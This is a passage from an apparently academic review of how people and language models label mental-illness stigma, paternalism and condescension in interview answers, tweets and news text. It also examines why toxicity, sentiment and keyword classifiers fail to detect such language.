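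Lester and O'Reilly (2021), in *The Social Construction of Stigma*, recommend studying stigma through discursive psychology, which closely examines conversations, often in everyday life or in institutions. An analyst using this approach would want to see the question, the answer and what came next. GPT-4o had all three for each snippet, but it lacked a clear rule about opinions attributed to others. The codebook's rule for the helping label covers only speakers who say they understand other people's refusal to help, and the participant who mentioned the neighbours did not express such understanding.

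Baes and colleagues wrote a more general rule for their benchmark of news excerpts and Reddit posts, and it leads to the opposite result. In the prompt, they instruct the model to answer "no" when a text mentions a negative attitude without endorsing or expressing it. Their example is a journalist who writes about negative attitudes towards schizophrenia without showing any. The rule is sensible for news, because without it a detector would wrongly flag articles about discrimination, as well as campaigners who repeat a slur to object to it.

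But a model that follows the rule literally should also pass the remark about the neighbours and "a lot of people would say he's dangerous", because both attribute a negative view to others without openly endorsing it. The rule therefore protects people who use others as cover as well as the journalist. Unlike them, the journalist usually gives some sign of disagreement or at least detachment, such as evidence that the attitude is mistaken or a quotation from someone harmed by it. A stricter rule could require such a sign before exempting a text, but it would then catch neutral reports that have none.

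Under the prompt, a text that "simply describes an incident of stigma" committed by someone else should also count as stigmatising. Under the human annotators' narrower guidelines, such a text counts only if the passage itself displays stigmatising language, treatment or beliefs. In one Reddit post, the writer complains that their stepfather dismisses their ADHD diagnosis and that their mother says they use it as an excuse. The annotators labelled the post as stigma because it describes real people dismissing the illness, even though the writer is the target. Models often missed it. The remark about the neighbours is still exempt because it describes only how people might react, not an actual incident.

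Baes and colleagues do record who is speaking. They separate stigmatising texts in which someone expresses or carries out stigma from those in which a person with a mental illness perceives or experiences it. These categories would cover a remark by Avery about neighbours and an openly hostile remark by a neighbour, but not a remark by a bystander who predicts other people's prejudice without stating their own opinion. For such remarks, a label meaning "attributes stigma to others, own view unclear" would probably be more accurate than either yes or no.

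The exemption's own effect on detection is unknown because Baes and colleagues added it to the prompt together with their other rules. With all the rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed more stigmatising texts.

### Four loose uses of psychiatric words

"Misuse of psychiatric terms" covers several kinds of speech that affect different people. A speaker can use a psychiatric word as an insult ("psycho"), as a metaphor for something that isn't a person ("schizophrenic weather"), as a casual self-description ("I'm so OCD about my desk") or as an amateur diagnosis of someone else ("he's obviously bipolar").

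Using a diagnosis as an insult is the easiest case to call stigma. The insult usually targets someone without the illness, but it hurts only because both sides think the illness is shameful. The best counterargument is that insults can lose their clinical meaning. "Idiot" was once a diagnostic category, and hardly anyone who uses it now is thinking of intellectual disability. French tweets suggest that "schizo" may be changing in a similar way. In *Psychiatry on Twitter*, Delanys, Benamara and colleagues (2022) found that 70 per cent of tweets containing "schizo" misused the word, compared with 25 per cent of those containing the full form, "schizophrène". Still, "schizo" is so close to the name of the diagnosis that a person with schizophrenia is unlikely to hear it as a different word.

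Calling the weather schizophrenic insults no one directly. It means that the weather keeps changing, and a defender could say that this is no worse than calling it moody, but one objection is that the metaphor only works if listeners accept the stereotype that people with schizophrenia are changeable and unpredictable. *A Comparison of the Psycholinguistic Styles of Schizophrenia-Related Stigma and Depression-Related Stigma* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2020), a study of Chinese social media, found this stereotype in 41 per cent of the stigmatising posts about schizophrenia, more than any other stereotype. Counts of posts can't show whether hearing the metaphor strengthens the stereotype.

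"I'm so OCD" is usually friendly and aimed only at the speaker. The concern is that it makes obsessive-compulsive disorder sound like a liking for tidy desks. *Measuring attitudes towards mental health using social media* treats trivialisation as a problem alongside stigma, and describes it as minimising behaviour in which people think of an illness as, among other things, easier to acquire. "So OCD" fits this description because it implies that being tidy is enough to have the illness. But the speaker might have OCD and be joking about it. The wording would be the same, so flagging it would sometimes mean correcting patients about their own illness.

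The amateur diagnosis is the most varied of the four. Li and colleagues include a post about someone throwing money around like paper towels, which ends, "Could this person have schizophrenia?" They coded it under the belief that people with schizophrenia are weird, which accounted for 929 of their 5,041 stigmatising posts. The writer seems to be making fun of a stranger by giving odd behaviour a medical name. But a worried parent could ask the same question about their son, and asking might lead to him seeing a doctor. People can also use an amateur diagnosis to dismiss what someone says, as when they tell a person in an argument that they are being paranoid. The wording doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. It helps to know whether the speaker is concerned for the person and whether they have any evidence of illness beyond the behaviour that annoyed or amused them.

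### How well models detect misused terms

In *Automatic Detection of Stigmatizing Uses of Psychiatric Terms on Twitter*, Moriceau, Benamara and Boumadane (2022) made the most direct attempt to detect such uses. They collected 22,579 French tweets from 2016 to 2018 that contained at least one of 90 psychiatric terms, including diagnoses, drug names and words such as "psychiatrist". Two clinical psychiatrists annotated 3,242 of the tweets. Their agreement on how a term was used was high (kappa of 0.83), well above that of Meng and colleagues' annotators on a broader question.

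| How the tweet uses the term | Tweets | Positive | Negative | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical use | 1,468 | 279 | 445 | 744 |
| Misuse | 1,385 | 10 | 1,188 | 187 |
| Irrelevant or unclear | 389 | – | – | – |

The researchers trained several models on 80 per cent of the annotated tweets and tested them on the rest. The best was a version of FlauBERT, a French language model, that they had first adapted to the subject using the unlabelled tweets. It found 82 per cent of the misuses, and 86 per cent of its misuse labels were correct, for an F1 of 0.84. Its F1 averaged 0.80 across the three types of use, compared with 0.63 for a simpler model based only on which words a tweet contained, so the surrounding context evidently helps.

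These are good scores for a small dataset, but the task is easier than detecting stigma. The annotators judged whether a term was used in its medical sense, and "misuse" covered every figurative use. Calling someone a "f*** autistic" is therefore in the same class as complaining that a person who keeps changing their mind must be bipolar. A model that scores 0.84 on this class may do much better on insults than on milder uses, and the published results don't give separate scores for the two.

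The sentiment labels don't measure prejudice against people with mental illness. About 86 per cent of the misuses were in negative tweets, which Moriceau and colleagues take as support for a link between misuse and prejudice. However, the annotators judged the opinion in the whole tweet, whether or not it concerned psychiatry. Someone who calls a politician bipolar is negative about the politician, and may or may not be prejudiced against people with bipolar disorder.

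A tweet can use a psychiatric term correctly and still be disrespectful, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. The writer tells women that bipolar disorder is a real illness and that they should stop using the word in their Twitter names, because they are not bipolar, just badly brought up. Under the annotation guidelines, this counts as positive because the writer defends the word's medical meaning. But the writer also insults a group of strangers and assumes that none of them has the diagnosis. If some do, the tweet denies their illness and blames their upbringing. A detector trained on these labels would learn to classify the tweet as positive.

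Li and colleagues' annotators labelled 26 per cent of 19,224 posts containing the Chinese term for schizophrenia as stigmatising, compared with 6 per cent of 15,879 posts about depression. The researchers then removed the name of the illness and trained models on counts of 13 types of word. The best model reached an F1 of 0.89.

The score of 0.89 looks like an outlier. The other three methods scored between 0.57 and 0.70 on the same task, and the winning method, logistic model trees, was no better than the strongest competitor on any of the study's five other tasks. The researchers also balanced the data so that half the posts were stigmatising. If the model finds 89 per cent of stigmatising posts and wrongly flags 11 per cent of harmless ones, then in 1,000 posts with the original mix it would flag 233 of the 262 stigmatising posts and 81 of the 738 harmless ones. Only about 74 per cent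 of the flagged posts would be stigmatising, even on the same platform and in the same language.

People use the names of many illnesses loosely, but they may do so more often with mental illnesses. *Areas of Interest and Stigmatic Attitudes of the General Public* (Alvarez-Mon, Llavero-Valero and colleagues, 2019) compared tweets about psychosis with tweets about breast cancer, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and HIV. Among tweets without medical content, 33.3 per cent of those about psychosis misused the term. The abstract gives the figure for the other illnesses as 1.15 per cent, but the counts beside it (853 of 7,419) come to 11.5 per cent. By those counts, misuse was about three times as common for psychosis as for the other illnesses, rather than the roughly thirty times that 1.15 per cent would imply.

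Some researchers look for misuse of psychiatric terms by measuring offensiveness. In a student thesis, *Examination of the Use and Misuse of Psychiatric Terminology in Public Discourse*, Kahlert (2024) applied an offensive-language model to 427,027 English tweets containing "neurotic" and 33,282 containing "neuroticism". This method can show how often people use the words abusively, but it is unsuited to detecting sentences like "I'm so neurotic about punctuality", which use the word loosely without being offensive.

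The 2026 benchmark by Baes and colleagues shows that the rules for metaphorical uses of psychiatric words remain unsettled. Their human annotators counted metaphorical uses of a diagnosis outside a clinical context as stigma in themselves. The researchers' rules for the models leave this out and list only negative traits, emotional reactions, treatment and demeaning language. Baes and colleagues also report that models often raised false alarms on metaphorical uses of mental-health language. Some of those metaphors may have been harmless even under the annotators' rule, but a model that flags a metaphor may also be applying the rule that only the humans received.

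### The "paranoid" examples

Meng and colleagues' evidence for misused terms consists of two uses of "paranoid" that don't match. In the main text, they mention a participant who described people with mental illness this way, but quote only that word. In the appendix, a different participant uses it to describe their own reaction. If Avery kept having angry outbursts, this participant would feel threatened, become self-conscious and "become paranoid that I would make them angry".

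The example in the main text, "paranoid", is an amateur diagnosis if it refers to Avery. It could be stigmatising because it suggests a different and more feared condition than Avery's depression. It also dismisses Avery's belief that strangers judge them harshly, which could be true, given how some participants talked about Avery. But "paranoid" is also the ordinary English word for someone who thinks that everyone is judging them, as the story says Avery does, so the participant may have been summarising the story in everyday language. A reader can't tell which from one quoted word.

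The appendix example is a casual self-description, and it is harder to call it stigmatising just because it uses a psychiatric word. The participant means only that they would worry too much and says nothing about people with paranoia. Someone could object that this trivialises a frightening symptom, but the same objection would apply to much ordinary conversation.

The rest of the answer is much better evidence for a stigma label. The participant would feel threatened and would "not want to continue being around them", which fits the codebook's definitions of fear and social distance. Even this is debatable, because the participant also says that "anyone yelling at me again and again" would make them uncomfortable. Under Baes and colleagues' rules, a negative reaction counts as stigma only if it is based on the person's mental illness, so the answer could be labelled as not stigmatising.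 Under Meng and colleagues' rules, feeling frightened of someone with a mental illness counts as stigma, even with the participant's explanation.

None of the rules in Meng and colleagues' codebook mentions psychiatric vocabulary, so neither the annotators nor GPT-4o was told to treat loose use of "paranoid" as stigmatising. The researchers may have noticed the loose use of a clinical word in answers that the model mislabelled for other reasons.

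## When do care and encouragement become paternalism or minimisation?

The other four patterns are more direct. The speaker, who seems to mean well, recommends help, promises to be careful, proposes teaching or predicts recovery. Many people who have been depressed would welcome some of this. If there is a problem, it is in what the speaker assumes about the person.

Rewording a remark can help to find the assumption in it. If another version gives the same advice or encouragement without the slight, the slight came from the phrasing. This doesn't work for every remark. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) point out that when people reword "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee", addressed to a disabled person, and try to keep the compliment, they often keep the low expectation behind it. The remarks that Meng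 and colleagues quote are easier to repair, because each contains advice, an offer or a hope that doesn't depend on the assumption. As with the first two patterns, their paper omits Nova's questions and the annotators' labels and suggests no rewordings.

### Coercive phrasing

One participant, apparently asked whether Avery's condition was a sign of weakness, answered "No weakness there" and said that Avery "definitely needs to talk to someone". Meng and colleagues object to "definitely need" because it imposes a decision, whereas a suggestion would respect the person's autonomy. "It might help Avery to talk to someone, if they want to" gives the same advice but leaves the decision to Avery.

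But "definitely" may only show how strongly the participant feels. We say that an overworked friend definitely needs a holiday without meaning to force them to take one. The participant doesn't say that Avery should have no choice, and "someone" could be a friend as easily as a psychiatrist. Nova also invited this kind of answer. In Meng and colleagues' sample interview, Nova ends Avery's story by asking whether the participant has any suggestions for Avery. When the participant recommends a hospital check-up, Nova calls the suggestion reasonable.

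Coercive remarks may be less common where nobody asks for advice. Baes and colleagues had a label for coercion but gave it to none of their 87 stigmatising texts. These were news articles and Reddit posts whose writers had not been asked whether a neighbour belonged in hospital. The comparison is loose because Baes and colleagues chose many of the texts for variety, and their annotators may not have counted "definitely needs" as coercion.

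### Differential support

Another participant said they wouldn't be afraid of Avery but would "always be aware of her delicate position" and choose their words "more wisely". This assumes that Avery is fragile in every conversation and that the speaker can tell what would hurt. The word "always" ties the caution to Avery as a person rather than to a bad day or a painful subject. The participant could have said, "I'd ask Avery whether there's anything they'd rather not talk about", which is still considerate but lets Avery decide what needs care.

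The participant's next sentence supports a kinder reading. They say that when "you" are depressed, you already feel so bad that "anything can make it worse". The "you" may mean people in general, or the participant may be remembering what they once needed. Avery's behaviour in the story is also a reason for tact, because Avery shouts and runs out when a colleague asks for their thoughts on the news. Someone who would be just as careful with any colleague who had done that is responding to the behaviour, not the illness.

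Even sincere tact can harm the other person. A colleague who is always careful about what they say to Avery may stop disagreeing with Avery or pointing out mistakes in Avery's work. Avery would then lose some of the standing that other colleagues have, even though no one said anything unkind.

This participant seems to be answering the question about fear, where the codebook's rule about extra caution clearly applies. If GPT-4o did not flag the remark, it may have given more weight to the opening words, "I would not be afraid". One could also argue that the model was right and the rule is too broad, because it gives a tactful friend the same label as a frightened stranger.

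### Patronising talk

A third participant rejected sending Avery to hospital and said that Avery instead needed "to be taught how to deal with everyday life". This assumes that Avery doesn't know how. But Avery has a job and takes courses for pleasure, and the story presents the neglected housework and falling performance as new. Depression has made familiar tasks hard. Saying "Avery might want some support in getting back to everyday life" suggests help without implying that Avery needs to be taught.

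"Taught" could just be a clumsy word for therapy. Some therapies do teach skills, such as breaking a day into manageable steps, and patients may ask for exactly that. The participant also says they aren't a doctor and wouldn't know what is best for Avery, so they don't seem to be claiming authority. The main point of the answer is that Avery should stay in ordinary life.

The verb "learn" still matters to some of the people who hear such remarks. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked disabled people to assess language models' explanations of hurtful comments, including "You should learn to be happy for other people." A participant explained that this comment oversimplifies disabled people's emotional struggles and unfairly makes them responsible for "learning" happiness. Describing happiness or coping as something to learn implies that someone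 who is still struggling has failed to learn it.

### Minimisation, and how it turns into blame

The last participant was friendly throughout. They would probably accept Avery, seemingly as a tenant, and would want Avery to feel free to talk to them. They said Avery "seems like a good person" with problems that "can be overcome if they want".

The condition at the end of that sentence leads to blame in three steps:

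1. Avery could overcome these problems by wanting to.
2. Avery still has them.
3. So Avery doesn't want to overcome them, or doesn't want it enough.

The participant states only the first step, but the second is obvious from the story and the third follows from them. In the attribution model, blame depends on whether the person could have controlled the cause of the illness. Here it depends on whether they can control their recovery, and the easier recovery is supposed to be, the more the person seems at fault for being ill. A speaker can therefore believe that Avery did nothing to cause the depression and still blame Avery for being depressed next year.

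The phrase "if they want" is especially hard on someone with depression. Avery has lost interest in the courses they used to enjoy and lacks the motivation to do housework, so the phrase makes recovery depend on motivation that the illness has weakened. "I think Avery can get through this, with time and the right help" expresses the same hope without that condition.

"If they want" could also be harmless if it means that the choice is Avery's and nobody should push them into treatment. Adding the phrase to the remark about talking to someone would improve it by turning an order into an offer. A detector has to work out what the words apply to before it can treat them as a sign of respect or blame.

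Nova may have encouraged this way of talking. In the sample interview, after the question about sympathy, it says it might see Avery's condition as "vulnerabilities that they should overcome". The questions came in random order, so some participants would have read this before answering the question about the tenancy.

Baes and colleagues also count it as stigma to present an illness as permanent or hopeless. They gave five texts that label, compared with nine for trivialising or minimising. To avoid both, a speaker has to say that recovery is possible without implying that it is easy or up to the person alone.

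Language models can at least describe how encouragement can turn into blame. Phutane and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the comment "You shouldn't let your disability hold you back." It answered that the comment ignores barriers and places "the onus entirely on the disabled person". A disabled participant made the same point by comparing the comment to telling a wheelchair user that they could get up the stairs if they believed hard enough. However, the researchers had prompted GPT-4 to look for ableism, and the comment mentions disability. The remark about Avery, by contrast, comes at the end of a friendly answer that was probably about a tenancy.

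Meng and colleagues' codebook covers the idea, since it lists "They can help themselves" as a stigmatising thought. But the rule applies when the subject is responsibility, and each snippet can have only one label. This may partly explain why GPT-4o missed responsibility more often than any other type of stigma.

### What a short text leaves out

Most of these cases would be easier to judge if the reader knew who was speaking to whom, whether the person had asked for help, and how ill they were.

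From a friend, "you definitely need to talk to someone" is pressure at most. A manager who says it to an employee whose work has slipped may be setting a condition for keeping the job. A psychiatrist with the power to detain the patient may be giving a warning. It also matters whether the person has asked for help, even indirectly. An unprompted offer to teach someone how to plan their day is presumptuous, but the same offer is kind if they have just said that they can't get through the day any more.

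Whether a remark is paternalistic or minimising can depend on how ill the person is. If a friend is talking about suicide, "you might like to talk to someone" is too weak, and most people would hope to hear "you need to talk to someone". If a friend has had a low fortnight after a break-up, weighing every word around them would be odd, and it's probably true that things will improve. Saying so to someone who hasn't been able to work for a year belittles their illness. A speaker who doesn't know how ill the other person is risks either minimising the illness or treating the person as fragile, and avoiding one makes the other more likely.

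Nova's interviews are unusual in all three respects. The participants talk about Avery to a chatbot, so Avery cannot hear or refuse the advice. Avery has not asked for any suggestions, but the interviewer has. The annotators had to imagine how the words would sound to someone in Avery's position, and sensible people could disagree about that.

The participants also had less information about severity than the annotators and models that judged their responses. Nova's story describes Avery as depressed but mentions no diagnosis. The annotators and models also had the clinical summary, which states that Avery was recently diagnosed with depression. A participant who spoke lightly of Avery's "problems" may have pictured something milder than the annotators did.

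### Why condescending pity has no label

Meng and colleagues' codebook has rules that touch on these patterns, but none of its labels covers the belief behind much paternalism that the person is less capable than the speaker.

This codebook does not cover pity that looks down on someone. Its "Pity" label, where such language would most obviously belong, stands for a lack of pity, and the label's only other rule is a catch-all for "mean opinions". The codebook's definition of a non-stigmatising text lists sympathy, assistance and friendliness as positive attitudes.

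Suppose a participant said, "I feel so sorry for Avery, bless them. I'd pay their bills and make all their appointments for them." Someone applying the codebook would reason roughly as follows:

1. The pity label doesn't fit, because the speaker is full of sympathy.
2. The helping label doesn't fit, because the speaker offers direct help without conditions.
3. The speaker expresses no blame, anger, fear or wish for distance, and doesn't mention treatment.
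4. Sympathy and assistance are both signs of a non-stigmatising answer.

A model that labelled this remark as not stigmatising would be following its instructions, but a human annotator might still feel that something was wrong. One of the two annotators reported noticing forms of stigma that the scheme didn't capture, and at first worried about reading too much into the answers.

If annotators put a condescending remark under the nearest available label, a model that keeps to the codebook loses points. If they label it harmless, a model gains points for treating it as harmless too. High scores on this corpus are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise condescension.

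Baes and colleagues solve part of the problem by separating a judgement from a feeling. They gave the label for the judgement, "pity/condescension", to eight texts. A second label, "pity", is for openly expressed sorrow or sympathy. No text in their benchmark received it, so the distinction makes sense in theory, but the annotators have hardly tested it.

Fong and colleagues list "patronising pity" as a prejudice, alongside fear, disgust, anger, contempt and discomfort. The eight open models they tested identified the right prejudice for an average of 48 per cent of the single-speaker messages and 34 per cent of the group dialogues. Those scores include harmless items, for which the correct answer is "none", so the models may have done even worse on messages that did express a prejudice. They were much better at detecting whether any stigma was present (69 and 74 per cent). Giving them definitions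 of the labels made little difference to most of the scores. The averages don't show how the models did on patronising pity specifically, but they suggest that models often detect stigma correctly and still misidentify the prejudice behind it.

### Datasets of condescending language

Computational linguists have mostly studied condescension separately from mental illness. For *Don't Patronize Me!*, Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020) collected 10,637 paragraphs of news from 20 English-speaking countries. Each contains one of ten keywords, such as "homeless", "refugee", "disabled" or "in need", none of which names a mental illness. The researchers looked for language that shows a superior attitude toward people or presents them as objects of compassion, and they excluded openly hostile text. They note that writers often use such language unconsciously and with the aim of helping.

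Two annotators read every paragraph, and a third settled the cases in which one saw clear condescension and the other saw none. Together they identified 995 condescending paragraphs. The first two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.41 when they could answer "no", "borderline" or "yes". It rose to 0.61 after the researchers removed every paragraph that either had marked borderline.

The annotators also marked seven techniques, several of which resemble the patterns in the interviews. "Authority voice" means advising people about their own situation, for example that they "can benefit by receiving counseling from someone", which is close to telling Avery to talk to someone. A "shallow solution" treats a deep problem as easily solved, much as minimisation does, and "compassion" is pity in flowery language. The table shows how well the annotators agreed on each technique and how well RoBERTa,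 the best model overall, recognised it.

| Technique | Annotator agreement | RoBERTa F1 | Random guessing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced power relations (the writer as rescuer) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Compassion | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Shallow solution | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Presupposition (stereotypes and unsupported assumptions) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Authority voice | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
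| Metaphor | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| "The poorer, the merrier" (hardship as ennobling) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Authority voice, the technique most like coercive phrasing and patronising talk, was the hardest for the annotators to agree on, and RoBERTa did not detect it well either. The model did best on techniques with typical vocabulary, such as "us", "they" and "help". Pérez-Almendros and colleagues suggest that the harder techniques tend to require knowledge of the world. To recognise a shallow solution, for example, a reader has to judge whether the solution would work. Similarly, a reader needs some idea of how depression usually goes to call the claim that Avery's problems "can be overcome" minimising.

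The dataset was later used for a competition, SemEval-2022 Task 4. *PALI-NLP at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) explains that teams had to say first whether a paragraph was condescending and then which techniques it used. The training set had 10,469 paragraphs. A paragraph counted as condescending even if both annotators had called it borderline, so neither annotator was sure of some of the answers treated as correct.

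Researchers still use the data. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and tested it on 1,046 paragraphs. It correctly flagged 52 of the 105 condescending paragraphs and wrongly flagged 40 others, for an F1 of 0.53. When they added nine slightly altered copies of each condescending training example to improve the model, it flagged nearly every paragraph.

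An F1 of 0.53 isn't comparable with the 0.71 that RoBERTa achieved in 2020, because the 2026 test had a smaller share of condescending texts. The share was a tenth in 2026 but must have been about a quarter in 2020, since random guessing had a precision of 25 per cent in those experiments and its precision equals the share of condescending texts. If RoBERTa made errors at the same rates on the 2026 mix, its precision would fall from 73 to about 48 per cent and its F1 to about 0.56. The two models are therefore probably about equally good, and neither result shows what a current large model could do.

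Other projects give the detector more context. *PclGPT* (2024) describes a language model trained further on *Don't Patronize Me!*, a Chinese dataset and TalkDown, which contains 74,000 pairs of Reddit comments and replies. The pairs show whom the writer is answering, which a news paragraph can't. In *CPCLDetector*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) added 103,000 user comments to a collection of Chinese videos, because detectors without them had failed to recognise some condescending videos. Their detector did better on the new collection, but they had also enlarged the dataset, so the comments may not explain all of the improvement.

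### Language models and disabled judges

Research on ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, is more relevant to the remarks about Avery because it covers many friendly comments, and some of the people judging them have psychiatric conditions. In Phutane and colleagues' study, 58 per cent of the disabled participants reported a psychological disorder, a category that included attention deficit.

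The researchers collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones, mostly from social media. They classed 113 of the ableist comments as implicit, meaning unintentional slights such as patronising praise or intrusive questions. Disabled people, non-disabled people and four language models then rated how ableist each comment was on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages were these:

| Rater | Ableist comments | Harmless comments | Difference |
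|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

Gemini rated the implicit comments significantly lower than the disabled raters did, and Claude rated them significantly higher. So not all language models missed subtle ableism, even in 2024. The differences in the last column, which don't appear in the paper, suggest that much of Claude's error came from a tendency to score everything high. GPT-4 separated the two kinds of comment about as well as the disabled raters did.

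These conditions were fairly favourable to the models. The prompt named ableism, and the researchers had found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about them. A remark that someone has already objected to is probably easier to recognise than one that goes unnoticed in an interview.

In the study, 40 other disabled people assessed the models' explanations, and some of their objections concerned intent. Llama often described a comment as "potentially condescending" or possibly well-intentioned. Many participants disliked this, and one replied that the comment was condescending whatever the speaker had meant. But another participant wrote that a question isn't offensive if the person asking it genuinely wants to understand. Both views are reasonable, and they lead to different labels for much of what people said about Avery.

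Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, found a more serious weakness in four small open models. They asked the models whether sentences were ableist toward autistic people and compared the answers with labels that two autistic graduate students had agreed on. Autism is not a mental illness in the usual sense, but the errors are relevant here. The models often accepted sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", even when given 58 examples in which people had labelled such language anti-autistic. The models also flagged words such as "aspie" when autistic people used them about themselves.

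These models seem to have treated clinical language as neutral. If larger models do the same, they may tend to miss paternalism that sounds like medical advice, including some remarks about what Avery needs. But Rizvi and colleagues tested models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and these were up to four times as likely as people to label text as explicitly ableist or as promoting stigma.

The most recent of these studies was more favourable to the AI. Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o write seven short stories about disabled characters, one of them about a character with a mental-health condition. GPT-4o and a group of disabled people with diversity training each marked, explained and corrected the ableist phrases. A second group of disabled people then compared the two sets of notes without knowing that one came from people. They agreed with both sets equally often, about 72 per cent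 of the time. Overall, 44 per cent preferred the AI's notes and 23 per cent preferred the human ones.

This is evidence that GPT-4o can explain subtle ableism in a way that disabled readers accept, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle ableism. GPT-4o was prompted to highlight every explicitly or subtly ableist phrase, so it didn't have to decide whether a story contained any. The readers rated only the phrases that each set of notes had highlighted, so overlooked phrases didn't lower the ratings. GPT-4o also contributed to the human notes by drafting summaries of the participants' explanations and corrections, which the researchers then edited.

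Disagreement within the first group may matter more for the remarks about Avery. Its members had all attended a tutorial, read the same definitions, and judged stories about their own type of disability. Even so, agreement among those who read the mental-health story on which sentences were ableist had a kappa of only 0.29.

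## Why do toxicity, sentiment and keyword detectors pass this language?

Most of the detectors described so far were language models asked about stigma or condescension. Many websites and research projects use simpler tools that score text for toxicity or sentiment, or search it for listed words. These tools are quick and cheap, but their developers built them to find something other than stigma.

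### What a toxicity classifier learns

A toxicity classifier predicts how people would label a comment. Its developers ask annotators to mark toxic comments, then train it to score similar text highly. What it can detect therefore depends on the question the annotators answered.

Perspective API, long the standard toxicity detector, mainly measured rudeness. Its maker, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the annotators' instructions were looser and let them count a comment as toxic if it met either condition. "Avery might be better off in hospital for a while" meets neither. A careful annotator would mark it as harmless, so a model trained on such annotators' labels gives it a low score. That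 score is correct by the tool's own standard, and the mistake is to treat it as a measure of stigma.

Perspective also scores each text without information about who is speaking or what came before. In Meng and colleagues' sample interview, Nova asks whether the participant would help Avery with work projects. The participant answers "no.." and later explains, "I need to be responsible for myself first". Without Nova's question, the second remark could be read as ordinary self-help advice.

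As of early December 2026, Perspective is due to shut down at the end of the month. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and won't help users move to another tool. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat Meng and colleagues' toxicity test with the same tool. Even now, a repeat could give different results, because Jigsaw has retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found about half as many toxic ones.

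The obvious replacements don't solve the problem. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Newer "guard" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written policy describing what to look for. A user could write a policy about stigma, but would have to define stigma well enough for a model to apply the definition. Researchers face the same difficulty when they prompt GPT-4o.

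### Toxicity and emotion in the interviews

Meng and colleagues used Perspective to compare the toxicity of their stigmatising interview answers with that of three other collections: microaggressions from Tumblr, implicit hate speech from Twitter, and texts about mental-health stigma written by ChatGPT. The interview answers scored lower than all three, although the first two are known for veiled hostility.

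This comparison partly reflects the setting. People tend to be more polite to an interviewer than on Twitter, so harmless interview answers would probably also score lower than harmless tweets. A comparison within the interviews is more informative. Meng and colleagues found that answers labelled as withholding help had toxicity scores indistinguishable from those of non-stigmatising answers. This is unsurprising because their codebook counts conditional offers of help as withholding help, and such offers can be polite.

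Toxicity classifiers also gave low scores to the ableist comments in the study by Phutane and colleagues, rating their toxicity at 2.46 on average, while disabled people rated it at 7.07. But the classifiers rated the harmless comments lower than disabled people did too, so some of the gap comes from how people and classifiers use the scale. We can't tell from the averages alone how well the classifiers separated the two kinds of comment.

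Meng and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on the interviews and measured how strongly each label was associated with six emotions. As one would hope, answers labelled "anger" were associated with anger (a coefficient of 0.45), and those labelled "fear" with fear (0.27). But answers labelled "coercive segregation" were associated with joy (0.40), more strongly than the non-stigmatising answers were (0.17). This may be because people who recommend treatment write hopefully about Avery getting better. A detector that looks for negative emotion would therefore tend to pass answers in which participants want someone else to decide for Avery.

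### What the tests on news and Reddit posts can show

Baes and colleagues labelled 87 of their 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts as stigmatising, then tested whether the output of each of four ready-made classifiers was related to the stigma labels.

| What the classifier measures | Test result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the whole text | χ² = 2.56 | 0.277 |
| Sentiment toward the named illness | χ² = 2.37 | 0.306 |
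| Hate speech | χ² = 0.06 | 0.813 |
| Toxicity | r = 0.064 | 0.169 |

The first three rows use a chi-squared test. For sentiment, the test compares the number of negative texts among the stigmatising ones with the number expected if sentiment and stigma were unrelated. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were unrelated. For sentiment it is about 28 per cent, far above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. Toxicity is a continuous score, so the researchers calculated a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring the r of 0.064 gives 0.004, so toxicity scores account for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in the labels.

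A high p-value doesn't prove that two things are unrelated, because a test on a small sample can miss a real relationship. Suppose a classifier called half of the harmless texts negative. With 87 stigmatising and 383 harmless texts, a standard power calculation suggests that the test would detect a gap of about 17 percentage points between the two groups four times in five, but a gap of 10 points only about two times in five. So the test could have missed a modest relationship between sentiment and stigma.

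But a useful detector needs a far larger gap. If a tool flagged 80 per cent of stigmatising texts and 20 per cent of harmless ones, 87 texts would be more than enough to reveal the difference. The sample is therefore large enough to show that sentiment and hate-speech tools are poor substitutes for a stigma detector on these texts, but too small to rule out some link between their scores and stigma.

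Toxicity is probably weakly related to stigma. Baes and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.60, which means that a randomly chosen stigmatising text has a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the two were unrelated, samples of this size would produce an AUC this far from 0.50 less than once in a hundred times. The correlation may not have shown this relationship because a few extreme scores can dominate it, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Baes and colleagues are right that toxicity is a poor guide to stigma, but their figures don't support the stronger claim that the two are unrelated.

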